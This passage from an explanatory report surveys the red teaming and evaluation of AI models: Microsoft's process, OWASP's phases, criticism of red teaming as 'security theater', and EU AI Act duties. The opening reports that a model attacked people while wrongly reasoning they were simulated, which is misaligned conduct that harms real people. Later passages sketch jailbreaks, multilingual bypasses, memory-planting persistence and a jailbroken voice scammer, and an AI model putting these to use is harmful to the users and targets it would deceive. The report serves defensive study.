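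Something like that happened in AISI's incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that can wrongly persuade itself that a real person is simulated could also do so outside a test.

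### Red teaming or evaluation

Companies often call all of this work red teaming, but in much of it nobody is attacking the model. In the Zero Energy test, AISI removed the safeguards to see how well the model could attack the network, so "evaluation" is the better word. OpenAI's trial with biologists and students was also an evaluation, because it measured an effect rather than searching for a fault.

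Oathout and colleagues call their cyber testing red teaming, which is accurate when skilled people try to get a model with safeguards to help them attack a system. Their work also involves evaluation, since experts have to judge how useful the resulting program would be.

Conduct tests are harder to classify as either red teaming or evaluation. Gray Swan runs the same scenarios on every model and calculates a rate, which is evaluation. But someone first has to imagine how an agent might go wrong and build a scenario where it could, which takes the same skills as red teaming. Microsoft's team uses a definition of red teaming that includes ordinary users who run into faults, and it could cover conduct tests too. Gray Swan lists its benchmarks separately from its public contests, but it uses attacks from the contests in its tests.

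Readers of the results most need to know whether the safeguards were on. With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range every time. With safeguards on, Gray Swan's testers had a 1.4% chance of getting the same model to help with chemical weapons in a single jailbreak attempt. The first figure measures an ability and the second measures a safeguard, in different fields, so neither can replace the other. A company that reports only that it "red-teamed the model for dangerous capabilities" has not said whether it tested the model's abilities or its safeguards.

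## Who does the testing and what the findings decide

Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). For each operation, somebody had to decide which harms to look for, who would test for them, how serious the findings were and whether the product could go on sale. Researchers who test an image classifier make most of these decisions when they choose a dataset and a bound.

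### From scoping to release

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of these terms come from conventional computer security. Reconnaissance means finding out what a system consists of, attack surface mapping means listing the places where an attacker could get in, and persistence means staying in after the first success. For example, an attacker can achieve persistence by getting an LLM agent to save planted text in its notes. An ordinary image classifier has no notes to save text in, so an attacker would have to change the model or its training data to get a similar effect.

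Red teams start planning by choosing which harms to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same LLM poses much less risk as a creative writing assistant than as a tool for summarising patient records. A small model that knows little about biology may not need to be tested on whether it helps with biological weapons. Larger Phi-3 models followed instructions better than smaller ones, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

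The team then needs access to either the version a customer would get or one with fewer safeguards. CSET (2025) suggests that teams testing safeguards always include an unguarded version for comparison. If the unguarded model can't answer a dangerous question either, the guarded model's failure to answer doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

Testers have to record enough for someone else to repeat the attack. For a classifier, the altered image is usually enough. An LLM's answers vary, so testers need to record the whole conversation, the product's version and how often the attack worked. If a prompt works 10% of the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and may dismiss the report.

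Microsoft rates findings against a "bug bar", which sets severity levels for security flaws and harmful content. Security flaws are easier to rate because testers can usually reproduce and explain them. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that testers who find harmful content may not know how often a prompt works, why it works, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful.

Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product's developers fix them. Some repairs are routine. For the application that processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, the developers updated the program and isolated it from the network. Jailbreaks have no such patch, so Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer through several rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles.

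Each repair needs a retest, and a few failed attacks are weak evidence that it worked. If a prompt works 10% of the time and the repair has no effect on it, a tester would have to try it 29 times before the chance of seeing no success fell below 5%. Even after 29 failures, the team has to try adaptive attacks against the repair.

Before release, other staff review the evidence. Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. It also reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare. One of these was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. The reviewers and the red team identified jailbreaks and planted instructions as key risks. The developers made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission.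 They released it through an early-access programme in March 2026 and more widely in June. Microsoft reports that the agent resisted attacks better, but gives no success rates.

The table compares an operation of this kind with a typical research test of an image classifier.

| Stage | LLM product | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the harm | Depends on the product and its users | A wrong label |
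| Testers | Security engineers, subject experts, speakers of other languages | People who can program attacks |
| Access | Often a customer's, sometimes a version with fewer safeguards | Usually the weights |
| Record | The conversation, the version and how often the attack works | The altered image and its label |
| Severity | Judged for each finding | Every wrong label counts the same |
| Repair | Further training, filters, fewer permissions | Mostly retraining on attacks |
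| Decision | Whether and how to release the product | Usually none |

Tests of commercial vision systems, such as MITRE's attack on a face identification service, can look more like the middle column.

### Testing the product as well as the model

A red team that tests only the model may report jailbreaks that a filter in the product would block, and may miss weaknesses that exist only in the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who intercepted encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot and used the lengths of the tokens to reconstruct the answers in users' private conversations. Safety training would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the services sent their data.

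Attackers who can choose among several weak points seldom need the most sophisticated method. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient attacks, and sometimes better. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been altered to fool a phishing detector. The pages' creators had cropped or masked parts of them or stretched a company's logo. On online forums, handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely than GCG's suffixes. This evidence reflects what attackers do now, when most models are easy to jailbreak. If simple attacks stopped working, more demanding ones would become more attractive, so a red team protecting a valuable target still has reason to try them.

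Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of test questions on many models. A benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of, whereas a red team can find new ones. For example, Microsoft's red team tested whether an LLM could run a scam by telephone. The testers jailbroke a model, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turned its text into speech and the victim's speech into text. The result was a working demonstration of an automated scammer, but finding out how many people would fall for one would take a different kind of study. Once a red team has found a harm like this, others can write a benchmark to measure it.

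### Why the team grew

In 2021 Microsoft's AI red team worked mainly on application security. As it ran more operations to look for harmful content, it began to need people who could recognise the harm. An LLM judge can usually detect hate speech in an answer, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found such judges less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the researchers sometimes had to ask specialists. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in Microsoft's evaluation of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. In the past year Microsoft has also worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

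Language is another reason to recruit more widely, because a model can fail differently in different languages. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of attack prompts. One had asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would damage their eyesight. The English answer said that it inevitably would and added a sarcastic remark about going blind now to save trouble later. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another interviewee got past a model's safeguards by mixing several languages in a single sentence.

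Speaking the language may not be enough to judge whether a prompt is harmful, because laws and customs differ too. One researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law was different at home.

Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines describe a situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user. Red teams also test for social harms that can arise without an attacker. In one operation, the red team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. With 50 images, an even split has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so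 this test could reveal a strong bias but might miss a weak one.

Testers can suffer from reading so much disturbing material, a problem that researchers don't face when they run PGD on ordinary photographs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a team needs mental health support and procedures that let people stop when they need to.

In July 2026 Microsoft formalised its search for outside help by announcing the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Through EXTRA, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its own operations when it lacks knowledge of a language, region or technical field. Siva Kumar writes that outside expertise is "essential" in many cases.

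One of the laboratories, at the University of Washington, studies the social side of AI safety. It received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). If the other laboratories received about the same, the total would be around $450,000, which is small for a company of Microsoft's size. The gifts come without conditions, so the researchers can choose their own questions and have no obligation to test Microsoft's products. The network of specialists will probably affect those products more directly.

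Many researchers outside the large companies work without this range of expertise. All 22 of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields. Nineteen studied single-message attacks, although several said that longer conversations can reveal failures that one message misses. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence about corporate red teams. The lack of outside expertise still matters beyond universities because other people reuse the prompts these researchers publish. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that those who reused a collection usually adopted its definition of harm too. One interviewee had made a list of stigmas to test and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States,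 so anyone who uses the list in another country will be testing for American stigmas.

### A finding that changed a release

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of how testing changed MAI-Image-1, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, before its launch in autumn 2025. The developers tested it in five steps:

1. They tried the model without filters and found that some prompts, especially jailbreaks, produced harmful pictures.
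2. They switched on filters that checked both the prompt and the finished picture.
3. They attacked the filtered system with Microsoft's own collection of adversarial prompts, and added more detectors to cover the borderline cases they found.
4. They tested the improved system on a public benchmark, where it blocked more pictures.
5. They looked specifically at child safety.

In the last step, the developers found that the model might draw children when the user had not asked for any, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". They lowered the threshold at which the filter blocked a picture. This also blocked more harmless pictures, but they accepted that because mistakes involving children could be so serious.

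The finding changed the product Microsoft released. The company describes the risk as minor and does not report a delay to the launch. It also does not say how many pictures the filter wrongly blocked, so outsiders cannot judge how serious that problem was. MAI-Image-1 is an image generator, but its testers, like those who test LLMs, had no correct answer to check its output against.

### "Security theater"

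In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether red teaming deserved the trust that companies and governments were placing in it. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, had mentioned red teaming eight times. The researchers reviewed 104 papers and six exercises: the 2023 DEF CON contest and the tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Claude.

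The six exercises had little in common besides being called red teaming. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some teams consisted of chosen experts, some of crowdworkers or members of the public, and one of language models. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, whereas crowdworkers and contest participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, so they could miss harms that were harder to elicit.

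Companies also differed in how much they disclosed. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full set of attacks. None came with a complete account of its cost. Without such details, customers can't tell whether the testing covered the risks that matter for their own use.

All six exercises found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Companies proposed or adopted repairs, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues suggest that releases may go ahead despite such findings because an internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking one, while an outside team may recommend it but has no power to enforce it.

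Outside researchers often had little effect as well. Several reported weaknesses to companies, but the weaknesses mostly remained. One exception was an attack that made ChatGPT print its training data. The researchers published their paper 90 days after first notifying OpenAI. Only after publication did the company make the attack less likely to succeed and ban it in its terms of use.

Of the 104 papers reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks on which people may reasonably disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues think the first group gets too much attention. This part of their argument is weaker, because a harm can be disputed and still be severe. For example, they put bomb-making instructions in the first group because some people find such answers acceptable in some contexts.

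They conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them safer. Still, in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. A report should state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met its goals, what the company did about the findings, and how else it tested the model.

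Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information, so the companies may have done more in private. A model's release is also weak evidence that its red team was ignored, since the company may have fixed the problems well enough. Their evidence is from 2023 and earlier, and findings have had larger consequences since then. For example, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, though only after the model had been released.

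### What a red team can reasonably promise

Red teamers tend to make more modest claims for their work than those Feffer and colleagues criticise. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that technical work alone cannot guarantee an AI system's safety, and that the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Twenty of the 22 people in the interview study described red teaming as a search through a space of prompts too large to cover. One said a set of attacks can never be representative, because people will always find new ones. The interviewees used red teaming to find failures, and some then fixed them.

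CSET's recommendations, based on a workshop in December 2024, start from a similar view. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and it measures security without improving it. CSET therefore recommends treating the results as a snapshot of one system under particular conditions. It suggests that companies:

- state what each exercise is meant to measure
- repeat exercises as the model and its safeguards change
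- test whole systems, including the other services an LLM exchanges data with
- release products to small groups first, to learn how people really use them
- publish enough for outsiders to assess the exercise and agree on good practice

It also suggests comparing safeguards by how many characters or words a tester has to change in a prompt to get past them. This would give text a rough equivalent of the distance between two images in vision research. The count could help compare two versions of the same model, but it would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a clever rewording may change only a few words and a long, rambling prompt may take no skill.

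CSET discusses legal liability as a way to make companies test more thoroughly, but notes that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open. Some of CSET's other recommendations have since become part of European rules.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, so only a few companies have to comply. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and order changes. It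 can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Article 55 does not specify who should attack the model or for how long. Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code lists red teaming as one way to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies, and asks for some open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. Safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must also match the abilities of likely attackers, for example by giving the model tools or more computing time.

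A company that signs the code may release a model only if, given the results, it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria that it set and justified beforehand. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again. Before release it must send the AI Office a report that explains its decision, describes how it ran each evaluation and what access the testers had, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation.

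These requirements address several of Feffer and colleagues' complaints, though only for the most advanced models. The company still writes its own criteria. The full report goes to a regulator, so customers and other researchers may learn much less from it.

The code also protects some outside testers. After release, companies must generally give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as private data and public safety. A company can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of a finding. The researchers who reported the ChatGPT attack waited 90 calendar days for OpenAI to act.

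Article 55 does not cover a classifier built for one purpose. Some vision systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. Developers of the most advanced LLMs already have a legal duty to test their models against attackers, while developers of high-risk vision systems have at least another year before their rules apply.
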